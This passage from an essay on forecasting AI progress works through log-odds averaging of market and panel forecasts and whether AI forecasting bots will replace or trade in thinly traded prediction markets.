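Rents that differ by a factor of 2.3 change the predicted score by 18 points. That may be enough to matter to the developer, but the table leaves out improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms will make each operation two to six times as effective over the year, they add more uncertainty than the rent does. If the two are independent, knowing the rent exactly would narrow the overall range, measured in log-odds, by only about a fifth.

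The chain also assumes a fixed budget. A university has one, but a large laboratory might respond to higher rents by raising more money. Rents may even be high because laboratories have already done so, in which case a forecaster who lowered the predicted compute of the whole industry would be adjusting it in the wrong direction. The chain is therefore most useful for predicting what smaller developers will be able to train.

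### Averaging a market and a panel

Now suppose that a contract on some AI milestone stands at 30 cents, read as 30%, and a panel says 50%. If the funder trusts them equally, it can average their log-odds:

(ln(0.3 / 0.7) + ln(0.5 / 0.5)) / 2 ≈ −0.42,

which converts back to about 40%. An ordinary average gives 40% too. The methods differ when one source is near zero. With the contract at 5 cents, averaging log-odds gives 19%, while an ordinary average gives 27.5%. For a distant AI milestone the lower figure isn't obviously better, because the 5 cents may reflect the cost of tying up money for years as much as anyone's doubts.

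An average is right only if the two sources have roughly the same evidence. Say the market and the panel both began at 20%, and each then found separate evidence that the other hasn't seen. The market's evidence raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.7, and the panel's raised them from 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4. Together they give

0.25 × 1.7 × 4 ≈ 1.7,

or a probability of 63%, higher than either forecast. Two sources that disagree at 30% and 50% can thus jointly support 63%, if they have learned different things.

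In practice, forecasters and traders see each other's forecasts. Suppose the panellists would have said 70% on their own, but saw the market at 30% and settled on 50%. If the funder then averages their 50% with the market's 30%, the market unintentionally gets three-quarters of the weight. The same problem arises when an AI forecaster looks up market prices online or a trader checks Metaculus before betting. Such checking has benefits, since Manifold traders reversed artificial price changes faster when Metaculus had the same question. But once one source has been influenced by the other, their agreement is no longer much evidence that either is right.

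A funder can limit this by collecting the panel's forecasts before showing it any prices. Metaculus did something similar in its spring 2026 comparison, hiding the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The funder should also check that the panel's forecast and the market price concern the same event. A forecast about "superhuman mathematics" and the price of a contract on one benchmark may differ by 20 points and both be right.

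### Will AI forecasters replace thin markets or trade in them?

If an AI system can answer almost any question for $8, a thinly traded market looks like a cumbersome way to get a forecast. Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, expects people to prefer a chatbot even where it is less accurate, because it can explain its forecast and answer follow-up questions. He has a stake in this prediction because he runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. But he also sees a lasting role for markets, since large public bets attract press coverage and give people a shared number to argue about.

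Conditional questions strengthen the case for replacing markets with AI forecasters. An AI forecaster has no traders to refund and can answer the causal question directly, or estimate outcomes under many combinations of background conditions and compare those that differ only in the policy. This advantage is still largely unproven. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

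Markets should have an advantage over AI systems when the relevant knowledge isn't public. For example, a broker may know about a late chip delivery that no AI system can read about because nobody has written about it. However, the rules may bar that broker from trading.

The alternative is to let the AI systems trade. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't think he could repeat it, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors had arrived. Bots can check hundreds of contracts a week, including those too small to be worth a person's time.

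Cheaper research also reduces the subsidy a market needs. With Hanson's automated market maker, the sponsor had to risk $344,000 to make a $10,000 investigation worthwhile for a trader, but would have to risk only about $275 for an $8 forecast that moves the price equally far. A foundation could therefore subsidise 1,250 questions for the same maximum loss. It could also buy 1,250 forecasts directly for $10,000, which is better if it only wants a summary of public information. The subsidy adds something to those forecasts if it attracts people who know more than the bots, or lets the better bots correct the worse ones.

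Adding more bots won't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In Metaculus's summer comparison, the average forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much worse result than that of the ten best bots alone. Many bots rely on the same few models and the same news, so they may make the same mistakes. A market full of them could trade heavily and still put a high probability on the wrong outcome.

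Suppose that in summer 2026 such a market had priced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem at 5 cents. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who had predicted AI's progress in mathematics. On a panel that reports its median, someone with his view would have had one vote among hundreds. In the market, that person could have kept buying from the bots until the price rose or they had spent all they were willing to risk. If the contract paid out, their profit on contracts bought at 5 cents would be 19 times what they paid.
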